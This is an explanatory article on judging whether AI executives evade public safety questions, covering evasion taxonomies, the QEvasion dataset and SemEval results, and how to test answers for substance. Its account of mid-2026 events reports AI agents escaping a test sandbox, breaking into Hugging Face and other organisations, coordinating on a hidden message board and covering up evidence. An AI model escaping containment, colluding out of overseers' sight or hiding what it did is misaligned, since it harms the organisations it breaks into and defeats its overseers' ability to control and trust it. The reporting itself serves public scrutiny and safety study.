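# How AI company leaders answer safety questions in public, and how to judge whether they are evasive

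## How AI companies speak about safety in public

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which the industry calls frontier models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Nvidia makes most of the specialised chips behind these systems. Leaders of all six companies appear regularly at product launches, in interviews and before lawmakers, where they face questions about whether the technology is safe.

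Critics often call AI company leaders' answers to safety questions evasive. An evasive answer appears to address the question but does not give the information the questioner asked for. Whether a particular answer is evasive depends partly on where the leader was speaking and what kind of question it was. Some leaders also have good reasons to withhold information.

### Where leaders speak

A keynote is the scripted speech at a product event. The company chooses the topics, writes the speech and takes no questions. It risks little more than its reputation by making a false statement, unless investors or a regulator can show that the statement misled them. Leaving safety out of a keynote is a choice of emphasis that people may criticise, but it is not an evasion, because nobody asked a question.

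Some companies let reporters ask questions after a keynote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions after his company's developer conference keynote on 29 September 2026 (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*). Reporters choose the questions, but the company decides who gets into the room and how long the session lasts. A reporter may get one follow-up before someone else asks about a different topic. The answers are on the record within hours, and rivals, former staff and other reporters can check them, though the speaker is not under oath.

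An onstage interview allows more follow-up, because one interviewer has perhaps half an hour and can return to a point three or four times. Much depends on the interviewer, whom the event's organiser usually chooses, and some stage appearances have no interviewer. In mid-September 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, held an onstage phone call with President Donald Trump in which, The Irish Times reported, the two argued against slowing AI development. As in a question session, a speaker who gives a false answer mainly risks losing credibility.

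A US congressional committee hearing is the least comfortable setting for the speaker. Lawmakers choose the questions, can interrupt, and can send written questions afterwards, although each member usually has only about five minutes. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something material commits a crime. The threat of prosecution discourages lying, but it does very little to discourage vague answers such as "I would have to check", which carry no penalty.

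In a written report, the company decides which questions to answer, and it has weeks to prepare and lawyers to read the drafts. Readers cannot ask follow-up questions, but they can go through the text line by line and compare it with what the company wrote six months earlier. False statements are riskier in some documents than in others. A material falsehood in a prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to people who may buy its shares, exposes the company and its directors to lawsuits from investors. A false statement in a blog post carries much less risk.

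### Five kinds of safety question

People who ask about safety want different things, and a good answer to one kind of question would not answer another. Five kinds come up often, and each appears here with an invented example.

1. What happened? "On what date did your staff first see the model leave its test environment?" Somebody at the company knows this or can find out.
2. How likely is harm? "What probability do you put on an AI system causing a catastrophe before 2035?" There is no run of past catastrophes to count, so the honest options are a personal estimate, with its grounds, or an admission of not knowing.
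3. What will you do if? "If tests show that your next model can help a novice make a biological weapon, will you release it?" The reply is a promise, and outsiders can check it only if the condition comes about.
4. Who is responsible? "Who approved running that test with the safeguards off?" A full reply names a person or an office, and may have legal consequences for both.
5. Why should we trust you? "Why should anyone accept a safety test that your own employees designed and marked?" Sincerity is no help here, because the question is about evidence that does not rest on the speaker's word.

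In practice, one question often contains several. "Could this happen again?" covers what happened, how likely it is to recur and what the company plans to do, and a leader who answers only one of these may have overlooked the other two.

### System cards

To support a safety claim, leaders often point to a system card, the document in which a company reports a model's abilities, safety tests and known failures. Google calls it a model card. That older term dates from 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a short standard sheet stating what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Cards for frontier models are now much longer and typically cover whether the model could help with weapons or hacking, whether it deceived its testers, and what safeguards the company added before release.

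Companies compare such results with thresholds in their own policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could no longer rule out that its upcoming Astra model would reach the framework's "Critical" level, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

A system card is a company's account of its own product, with tests that the company mostly chose, but it can contain things that the company's leaders do not volunteer on stage. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, pointed out that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol contained some warnings of the kind of trouble that followed in July 2026. Companies normally publish a card when they release a model, so an unreleased model may not have one, and an unreleased model did most of the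 damage that summer.

### July to September 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed an intrusion into its systems and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent (software that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step). Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. Metz, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, reported that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with their safeguards lowered. The models got out of the sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face to look for secret information that would help them with the test. According to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, no OpenAI employee directed this, and none knew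 of it for several days.

Many later questions were about the dates of the incident. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives OpenAI's own chronology. The agents were active inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or products.

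That chronology starts too late. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in a technical report published on 26 August, acknowledged seeing models escape their sandbox in late May and letting the evaluation continue. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says the agents hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing. Both accounts may be true, if staff noticed the escapes but did not see where they led, but the difference matters when deciding who is responsible. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) notes that some security researchers blame the whole affair on human error in setting up the test, while Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw a new category of attack that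 concerned the entire field.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that more than 1,000 agents, which OpenAI's researchers had accidentally given impossible tasks, had coordinated on a hidden message board and covered up evidence of what they did. The 91-page account is incomplete because, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI let the investigators examine only the week of the Hugging Face attack and gave them six days in its offices to do it. With so little time, they used AI models to read the transcripts, and METR's chief scientist found those models "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the agents' compromise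 of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important than the part the investigators got to see.

By 25 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about harmful or unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reported that three versions of Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, after a configuration error gave the models internet access.

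On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had passed 115 million views by the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found the departure more striking because Anthropic had made responsible development a core part of its identity.

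Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice their fear in private (quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). This is thin evidence, because it is one man's report of private conversations, with no names or documents. Fortune (2026) also complained that his thread as a whole gave no specific instances of negligence. In Coxon's favour, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up its importance.

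Colleagues also backed Coxon on the substance. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger's statements support Coxon's account of what insiders believe, but they somewhat weaken the claim that insiders hide it, since a senior researcher gave an alarming number under his own name. Coxon took the case to lawmakers in October.

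Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a 3,800-word essay calling for a slowdown. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei argued that a swarm of agents just as badly aligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He had thought little of the case for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now wrote that an extra year or two would be well spent.

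The essay sets out a plan in three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This might need waivers from antitrust law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains.
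- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all. Amodei was himself doubtful about how far this could go.

In the essay, pacing means that models keep improving, but with enough time between steps to make them safe and for outsiders to confirm it. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) notes a further limit, that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese rivals allows. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman publicly agreed the same day and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Huang dismissed the need for new regulation.

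### Reasons for not answering

One good reason a leader might have had for saying little about any of this is that the company did not yet know the answers. In July OpenAI (2026) put off a full account until it had finished a review with outside advisers, and promised a technical report within weeks. Many people wanted more immediately, including Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who is quoted in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). Later evidence partly supports OpenAI's decision to wait. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over its six days on site. OpenAI first thought the breach was a security problem and only later traced it to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, as it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.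 A confident explanation in July would probably have been wrong. Uncertainty of this kind is temporary, though, and OpenAI published its report five weeks after the first disclosure.

Security is another good reason to withhold details. Delangue asked OpenAI to release complete traces of what its models did, and Jacobs observes that these would probably expose in detail how the systems behave once their safeguards are loosened. OpenAI also said it would generally withhold the names of affected organisations that needed protection. A company can still give a date or a number despite these concerns. When MeriTalk asked for more details about the organisations and the incidents, it got no response, which is different from a refusal with a reason.

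Leaders are careful about what they say in public, especially about responsibility, because anyone who sues can quote their admissions in court. Delangue asked OpenAI for computing power instead of suing, but a company that has notified dozens of other organisations cannot count on all of them not to sue.

When a company is about to list its shares, US securities law restricts how it can promote them outside the prospectus, and lawyers commonly tell executives to keep quiet until the sale is over. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and had published its prospectus by the end of September. Amodei's essay, which discussed catastrophic damage, came out between those dates. The rules evidently allowed a chief executive to discuss danger at length, so a pending listing cannot excuse every silence on the subject.

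It is harder to judge whether a company is being evasive when it withholds information for commercial reasons. Qubit reports that under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators may publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company may redact only what is sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons. Commercially sensitive information could include both a training method that rivals could copy and a bad safety result just before a share sale.

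Other reasons for withholding information mainly serve the company or the speaker, such as escaping blame, protecting sales or the share price, and keeping regulators away. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building dangerous technology because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The same pressure affects what their leaders say about it. Leaders don't state such motives in public, and outsiders can't see them directly, so "we are still investigating" sounds the same from an honest speaker as from one who is stalling. An outsider can ask what information the stated reason covers and when that reason will no longer apply, then ask again on that date.

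## How researchers tell an answer from an evasion

Most research on evasive answers concerns politicians. Psychologists and linguists have studied political interviews since the 1980s, and computer scientists now use interview transcripts to build software that sorts clear answers from unclear ones. The categories these researchers use also apply to a chief executive's answers, but several of their numerical findings do not.

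### Why people equivocate

Researchers call a vague or indirect answer equivocation. In 1988 the psychologist Janet Bavelas and colleagues proposed that it comes more from the speaker's situation than from their character. On their account, people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them and they still have to say something. Ji (2008), in a thesis on British broadcast interviews, calls this an "avoidance-avoidance conflict" and blames it on hostile questions, which became more common over forty years as interviewers grew less deferential.

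A chief executive faces such a conflict when a reporter asks on launch day whether the new model could help somebody build a weapon. Saying yes invites bad headlines and perhaps a regulator's attention. Saying no makes a promise that a single incident could break, and refusing to say sounds like a yes. Replying "We take safety extremely seriously" avoids all of these problems, at least for that day.

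Under this theory, someone who is vague because of the situation should answer plainly when a direct answer would cause them little trouble. An executive who gives exact figures for speed and price but is vague about test results is probably reacting to the question. This does not clear the executive of blame, because the company's own wrongdoing, such as skipping a safety test, may be what makes a direct answer damaging.

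Clayman (2001), in *Answers and Evasions*, thought the public's view of politicians as evasive had some merit, but he also found their resistance to questions understandable, given how adversarial journalism had become. Some of that resistance comes from coaching. Clayman gives an example from the 1992 US election, when a media adviser used a commercial break to tell Al Gore, Bill Clinton's running mate, not to be afraid of redirecting questions. If interviewers asked about abortion, the adviser said, Gore should just say that he wanted to talk about the new direction for the country.

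### Reply rates

In 1993 the British psychologists Peter Bull and Kate Mayer published a typology of the ways politicians fail to answer questions. Their method starts from what the questioner requests, such as a yes or no, a time in response to a "when" question, or a choice in response to an either-or question. A response that supplies the requested information is a reply, and one that supplies none of it is a non-reply. Incomplete answers and answers by implication fall in between.

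Bull later grouped the non-replies under twelve headings. A politician may:

- ignore the question
- acknowledge the question without answering it
- question the question
- attack the question
- attack the interviewer
- decline to answer
- make a political point
- give an incomplete answer
- repeat an earlier answer
- claim to have answered already
- apologise
- take the question too literally

Some of these headings cover several techniques. Making a political point, for instance, includes attacking opponents and talking up one's own side, and a company with rivals can do much the same. By the time of LSE's *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May*, the researchers had counted 37 ways of not replying. Not all of them are evasive. A speaker who attacks a question because it rests on a false premise is openly telling the audience why they won't answer it directly.

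Researchers can also use the typology to calculate a reply rate, the share of questions that receive a direct answer. According to LSE, the mean reply rate was 46 percent across 33 interviews with British party leaders broadcast between 1987 and 1992, and rates were similar in 26 interviews from the 2015 and 2017 elections. Bull also cites an independent study by Sandra Harris, which found that Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock answered 39 percent of questions directly in other interviews. People who are not politicians gave clear answers to 70 to 89 percent of questions in televised interviews.

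That gap does not prove that politicians are more inclined to evade than other people, because interviewers ask them different questions. Bull (2003), in *Slippery politicians?*, asked whether equally slippery interviewers might be forcing them to evade. A reply rate also counts every question equally, so an executive who answered nineteen questions about pricing and evaded the only one about a failed safety test would score 95 percent.

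### Nine labels for an answer

A list of 37 techniques is too long for most people to apply consistently, and it divides answers so finely that software has too few examples of each technique to learn from. In 2024 a group led by Konstantinos Thomas at the National Technical University of Athens reduced it to nine labels, grouped into three levels of clarity. The table gives invented answers to the question "How many weeks did outside testers have with the model before you released it?"

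| Level | Label | What the speaker does | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the requested information in the requested form | "Three weeks." |
| Ambivalent reply | Implicit | Gives the information without stating it outright | "They got it on the 1st and we released it on the 22nd." |
| Ambivalent reply | General | Responds too broadly, without the detail requested | "They had plenty of time." |
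| Ambivalent reply | Partial | Gives only part of the information | "One of the two teams had three weeks." |
| Ambivalent reply | Dodging | Ignores the question altogether | "This model writes better code than anything we've built." |
| Ambivalent reply | Deflection | Starts on the topic, then makes a different point | "Outside testing matters, which is why governments should fund more of it." |
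| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | Acknowledges the question and refuses | "I won't discuss our testing schedule." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Admits to not knowing | "I don't know. Our head of safety would." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | "Do you mean this version or the preview?" |

The group defined the levels by how many readings a response allows. A clear reply allows only one. An ambivalent reply looks like a valid answer but allows several. In a clear non-reply, the speaker openly withholds the information. Labelers do not have to guess whether the speaker meant to mislead. The group had noticed that some listeners find a somewhat vague answer evasive while others find it merely indirect, often depending on what they already believe about the speaker.

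An ambivalent reply is therefore not always an evasion. Dodging and deflection withhold the requested information while appearing to respond, but an implicit reply supplies it to a listener who can work it out. General and partial replies need a closer look, since the speaker may be holding back a detail or may have lost track of a long question. Clear non-replies are not evasions either, because the audience knows that the information is missing. In *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, however, Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026) gave their software some instructions that treated everything except an explicit answer as a form of evasion, which would include an honest "I don't know".

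The labels also say nothing about truth. "Three weeks" is an explicit reply even if the testers had three days.

### The QEvasion data

To try out the taxonomy, the group built a dataset called QEvasion from transcripts on the White House website. According to Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, the dataset draws on 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden from 2006 to 2023.

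Interviewers often ask several questions at once, so the group used ChatGPT to separate them and match each one with its part of the answer. Suppose a reporter asks an AI executive, "When did you find out about the breach, and who approved the test?" and the executive replies, "We found out on the Tuesday, and we've since changed how we approve tests." Treated as one item, this looks like half an answer, but after the split, the first question has an explicit reply and the second has a deflection.

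Three annotators, supervised by a political science expert, checked ChatGPT's splits against the full transcripts, added any questions it had missed and labelled each response. The group also planted 31 altered items, whose split versions pointed towards a wrong label, and the results showed that the annotators were reading the full text.

The dataset has 3,448 training items and 308 test items. According to Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, each training item has one evasion label, while three annotators independently labelled each test item. The majority label normally stands, and the expert decides when all three differ. In the training data, 59 percent of responses are ambivalent, 31 percent are clear replies and 10 percent are clear non-replies. Dodging accounts for a fifth of all responses. The dataset may be less varied than its size suggests. Prahallad,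 Choudarypally and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering*, had only 2,061 different question-answer pairs left after removing duplicates.

### How far annotators agree

If two careful readers give the same answer different labels, a critic who calls it a deflection is reporting a judgement that others may not share. Researchers measure how often this happens with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The version for three or more annotators, Fleiss' kappa, is

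κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over all items, and Pₑ is the share who would agree if they handed out the same mix of labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In a simple example, three annotators label each of four answers "clear" or "ambivalent". All three call the first answer clear and the second ambivalent. The third gets two votes for clear and one for ambivalent, and the fourth gets the reverse. All three possible pairs of annotators agree on each of the first two answers, but only one pair in three agrees on each of the others, so the average agreement is P = (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓) / 4 = 0.67. Half of the twelve votes are "clear" and half "ambivalent", so two random votes match with probability Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.33. Although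 pairs of annotators agreed two-thirds of the time, their agreement was only a third of the way from chance to perfect.

The original QEvasion study reported a kappa of 0.644 on the three levels and 0.48 on the nine labels, according to Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos (2026) in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*. By the usual convention, the first is substantial agreement and the second is moderate. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien found that all three annotators chose the same one of the nine labels for only 41 percent of the 308 test items. Two annotators agreed on another 49 percent, and all three chose different labels on the remaining 11 percent.

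Sage and Greco note that annotators almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (kappa 0.97). Agreement fell to 0.65 between clear and ambivalent replies. Among the nine labels, the most common disagreements in the test items were between general and implicit (24 cases), explicit and implicit (23), and deflection and dodging (16). People can reliably tell when a speaker has refused to answer, but they are much less reliable at judging whether a loosely worded answer counts as an answer, which is the issue in most public arguments about evasion.

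Better training and simpler questions may help annotators agree. In *PolERo*, Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) applied the same taxonomy to 3,574 exchanges with Romanian presidents and reached a kappa of 0.843 on the levels and 0.678 on the labels. They discarded multi-part questions instead of splitting them, which removed one source of confusion. But kappa for deflection was only 0.364, the lowest of any label.

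### Software that looks for evasion

SemEval, an annual competition for language software, used the taxonomy for one of its 2026 tasks. Thomas and colleagues, who organised the task, report that 124 teams registered. One subtask was to assign each answer to one of the three levels, and the other was to choose among the nine labels. The ranking used 237 new items, each labelled by two annotators. A system's choice counted as correct if it matched either annotator's, which is fairly generous.

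The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For dodging, precision is the share of answers labelled as dodges that are dodges, and recall is the share of real dodges that the system finds. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a system that misses most dodges scores low even if its precision is high. The best system that Tran Tan and Dinh Thien tested had a precision of 83 percent for dodging but found only 10 of 54 dodges, a recall of 19 percent, which gives an F1 of 0.30. The competition averaged F1 over all the labels with equal weight, so rare labels counted as much as common ones.

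TeleAI won both subtasks, scoring 0.89 on the three levels and 0.68 on the nine labels. The runners-up scored 0.85 and 0.61. The organisers first reported that the winning score on the nine labels only equalled a baseline from the 2024 study. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien report that the organisers later revised the baselines to 0.82 for the levels and 0.57 for the labels, both of which TeleAI beat. The competition took place in January 2026, so newer models might well score higher, although disputed labels limit what any score can mean.

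TeleAI did well on the three levels by first choosing one of the nine labels and then converting it to the matching level. Mistakes in the label often don't change the level, because dodging and deflection, for example, both count as "ambivalent". In the third-placed system, by Tzouvaras and colleagues, 58.5 percent of the errors on the nine labels left the level correct.

The software tended to make errors on the same distinctions that the annotators found difficult. When Tzouvaras and colleagues checked their system on the 308 test items, 46 of its 53 errors on the levels came from confusing clear and ambivalent replies. It never labelled a clear reply as a clear non-reply. Its error rate was 11 percent where all the annotators had agreed on the level and 33 percent where only a majority had. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports the same main confusion in a quite different system.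 Tran Tan and Dinh Thien found that their system labelled 42 percent of implicit answers as explicit, apparently because it treated staying on topic as a sign of directness.

### What counts as deflection

Some disagreement comes from the definitions. Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, kept close to the original wording and told their software that a deflection starts on topic but then makes a different point. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien described deflection as a shift to a specific tangent, such as an attack or self-praise, "to avoid the core inquiry". Tzouvaras and colleagues had their software check, as one step, whether the speaker shifted blame.

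The wording of the definition of deflection can decide how an answer is classified. Suppose a reporter asks an executive whether a model failed a test, and the executive says that testing is hard and the whole field needs better methods. Under the original wording this is a deflection, because it starts on testing and makes a different point. Someone using the narrower wording would look for an attack, self-praise or blame, find none, and might call the answer merely general. The narrower wording also involves judging the speaker's motive, which the taxonomy was meant to avoid. The original wording is safer for judging executives, since a critic can apply it to a transcript without claiming to know why the speaker changed the subject.

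Dodging is also hard to classify. In the taxonomy, it is an ambivalent reply, but Turk and colleagues also tried a simpler set of instructions that classed ignoring the question as a clear non-reply. The simpler version has some merit, since if the question is how long the testers had, a reply about coding ability plainly does not answer it. But the speaker has not admitted to withholding anything, and a distracted listener may not notice the omission.

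### From presidents to executives

The categories carry over well because they describe how an answer relates to a question, whoever is speaking. Researchers can also use the same procedure, splitting up compound questions and having several people label each response separately before comparing their labels.

The 46 percent reply rate for British party leaders can't serve as a benchmark for an AI executive at a product launch. Rates differ widely even between presidents of different countries. Ștefan and Nisioi found that 55 percent of replies were clear in Romania, against about 30 percent in the American data, though some of the gap may come from their decision to drop multi-part questions. Thomas and colleagues warn that evasion depends on institutions, media formats and political culture, and that their results may not hold even for other political settings such as press briefings.

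Executives also face different questions from presidents, who often have to defend policies or give opinions. Many questions about AI safety are factual, and a system card or an outside investigation may later confirm or contradict the executive's answer. "I don't know" can be more suspicious from a chief executive whose staff ran the test than from a president asked about another leader's plans. But an executive may also have good legal reasons for refusing to answer that a president would rarely have.

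Software trained on presidents' answers may not work on executives' answers. Sage and Greco first trained theirs on executives' answers in earnings calls, where companies discuss their results with investors, but this did not consistently improve how well it judged presidents' answers. Thomas and colleagues caution against using any such software as stand-alone evidence about a speaker. Such software also works only from text, so it misses the tone, timing and facial expressions that audiences use to judge an answer.

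### Whether listeners notice

Audiences, unlike annotators, don't have the question in front of them or a list of labels to choose from, so they may miss an evasion. The psychologists Todd Rogers and Michael Norton tested this in four studies. In one experiment, described in Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* (2012), they recorded a speaker answering a question about universal healthcare. They then attached the same recorded answer to three different questions: the original, one about illegal drug use and one about the war on terror. Separate groups each watched one version and judged how truthful the speaker was. Because every group heard the same answer, only the question could explain a difference in their judgements.

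Viewers found the speaker untrustworthy, dishonest and unlikable when he answered a question about the war on terror by talking about healthcare, according to the researchers' summary in The Jury Expert. The drugs question was closer to healthcare, and a dodge of that kind can go unnoticed. Rogers and Norton explain in *The Artful Dodger* (2011) that listeners are usually busy deciding whether they like the speaker and do not check whether the answer fits the question.

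In the other studies Rogers and Norton varied what listeners attended to and how well the speaker spoke:

- When they prompted listeners to look for dodges, the listeners rated a dodging speaker more negatively (Study 2).
- Listeners preferred a speaker who fluently answered a similar question to one who answered the actual question haltingly (Study 3).
- Keeping the question visible during the answer helped listeners to detect a dodge (Study 4).

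The third study suggests that executives who answer honestly but awkwardly are at a disadvantage, and that media training helps even when the trained answer is beside the point. The other two studies are more encouraging. Rogers told Pacific Standard's *Great Debate* that people are "fantastic" at spotting dodges when that is their explicit goal. Most of the time, they don't have that goal. A critic with a transcript can recreate the conditions of the fourth study by writing each question above its answer and reading the two together.

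The studies showed staged recordings to ordinary viewers, so the findings may not hold for specialist reporters, who come wanting particular facts. But the results suggest why a deflection, which starts on the topic, is more likely to succeed than a complete change of subject.

### Altman before the Senate, May 2023

A hearing on 16 May 2023 shows how the labels apply to a real exchange, and how much they depend on quoting the question in full. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists three witnesses before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology: Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and critic of OpenAI.

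Senator Richard Blumenthal began by quoting Altman, who had written years earlier that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and said that jobs were his own biggest nightmare. He then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared his concern.

When Altman was asked about his worst nightmare, he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would probably automate some jobs entirely, but that he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be". The Decoder, which quotes him in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs*, says that he "initially dodged" the question.

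It is fairer to judge each part of the question separately. Blumenthal asked whether Altman shared his concern about jobs, and Altman responded to that. Blumenthal also asked what Altman feared most, and Altman did not say. On that part, his answer is an ambivalent reply, and deflection is probably the best label, because he took up a subject the senator had raised and used it to make an optimistic point. The mistake was also easy to make, since Blumenthal had mentioned jobs twice. The transcript cannot show whether Altman used the subject to avoid the other question or was simply following the senator's lead.

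Marcus, another witness, spoke later in the same round. After discussing the effect of AI on work himself, he said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Raw Story's *OpenAI CEO reveals his biggest fear to Senate panel* quotes him as saying that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", and he thought it relevant to find out. In effect, he reminded everyone of the question, as Rogers and Norton had done in their fourth study. Blumenthal then repeated the question.

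This time Altman briefly returned to jobs and then answered. He said his worst fears were that the technology industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He added that this could happen in many different ways and was why OpenAI was founded. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI* (2023) and CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* both opened with this second answer, so someone who read only the openings would have had no reason to suspect that Altman had needed a reminder.

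The second answer is more direct, but annotators might well disagree about it. One could call it explicit, because the senator asked for a fear and Altman named one. Another could call it general, because "significant harm" covers anything from mass fraud to human extinction. "General" seems the better label, because Altman had already given a more specific answer in public. The Decoder points out that earlier that year he told the newsletter StrictlyVC that the worst case was the extinction of humanity.

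## How to test whether an answer has substance

A substantive answer is specific enough that an outsider could show it to be wrong. If a reporter asks whether a company tested its new model for dangerous abilities, "Yes, extensively" is an explicit reply under the clarity taxonomy, but it tells the listener almost nothing. Nobody could show it to be wrong, because "extensively" could describe almost any amount of testing.

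### Five checks

1. Is it specific? A specific answer names the model, the test and the date. "Our models" could mean the one on sale or a stronger one that the company has not released.
2. Could an outsider find it false? It helps to imagine what evidence would contradict the answer. "We take safety seriously" is compatible with any test result, and with no tests at all.
3. Does a promise name a trigger and a consequence? The trigger is an event that outsiders could recognise, and the consequence is what the company will then do. "We will act responsibly if risks emerge" contains neither.
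4. Does it match the company's own documents, such as its system cards, safety policies and filings?
5. Does it match what the speaker said before? People can change their minds for good reasons, so a mismatch calls for an explanation and does not by itself prove dishonesty.

A critic can tell from the words alone whether an answer is specific, whether it could be proved false, and what the terms of any promise are. Comparing the answer with documents and earlier statements takes research, and only works if the answer is specific enough to compare.

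The detail must also address the question. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) studied executives' answers to financial analysts in earnings calls. When asked "how much", executives sometimes described specific actions but gave no number. The researchers' software labelled such answers direct, but human annotators did not.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a reporter asks the chief executive of Halden, a fictional AI company, whether its new model H4 could help a novice make a biological weapon, and what Halden would do if so. An empty answer might be, "Safety is at the core of everything we do. We tested H4 extensively with leading experts, and we would never release a model we weren't confident in."

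A substantive answer might be: "In March we gave 60 people with no biology training a planning exercise. Half used H4 and half used only a search engine. The H4 group got 31 percent of the steps right and the others got 27 percent. If the gap between the groups exceeds ten points for a later version, we won't release that version until an outside laboratory has repeated the test with new safeguards and found a gap below ten."

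| Check | Empty answer | Substantive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Gives no test, date or result | Gives the model, month, method and both scores |
| Could an outsider find it false? | No, since any testing could pass as "extensive" | Yes, from the test records or by repeating the test |
| Trigger and consequence? | The trigger is Halden's own confidence, which outsiders cannot observe | A gap above ten points stops the release until an outside laboratory finds a smaller one |
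| Matches documents? | Almost any system card would fit | A reader can look for the same scores in H4's system card |
| Matches earlier statements? | The executive could say the same about every model | A reader can look up last year's limit |

The answer is still substantive even if a reader finds that last year's limit was five points and that Halden has doubled it without saying so. A statistician could also object that with only 30 people in each group, a four-point gap may be due to chance. Both criticisms are possible only because the executive gave numbers. Security might justify keeping the steps of the exercise secret, but it doesn't usually justify withholding the scores.

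### Why cheap talk carries little information

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not directly cost or benefit the speaker. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her.

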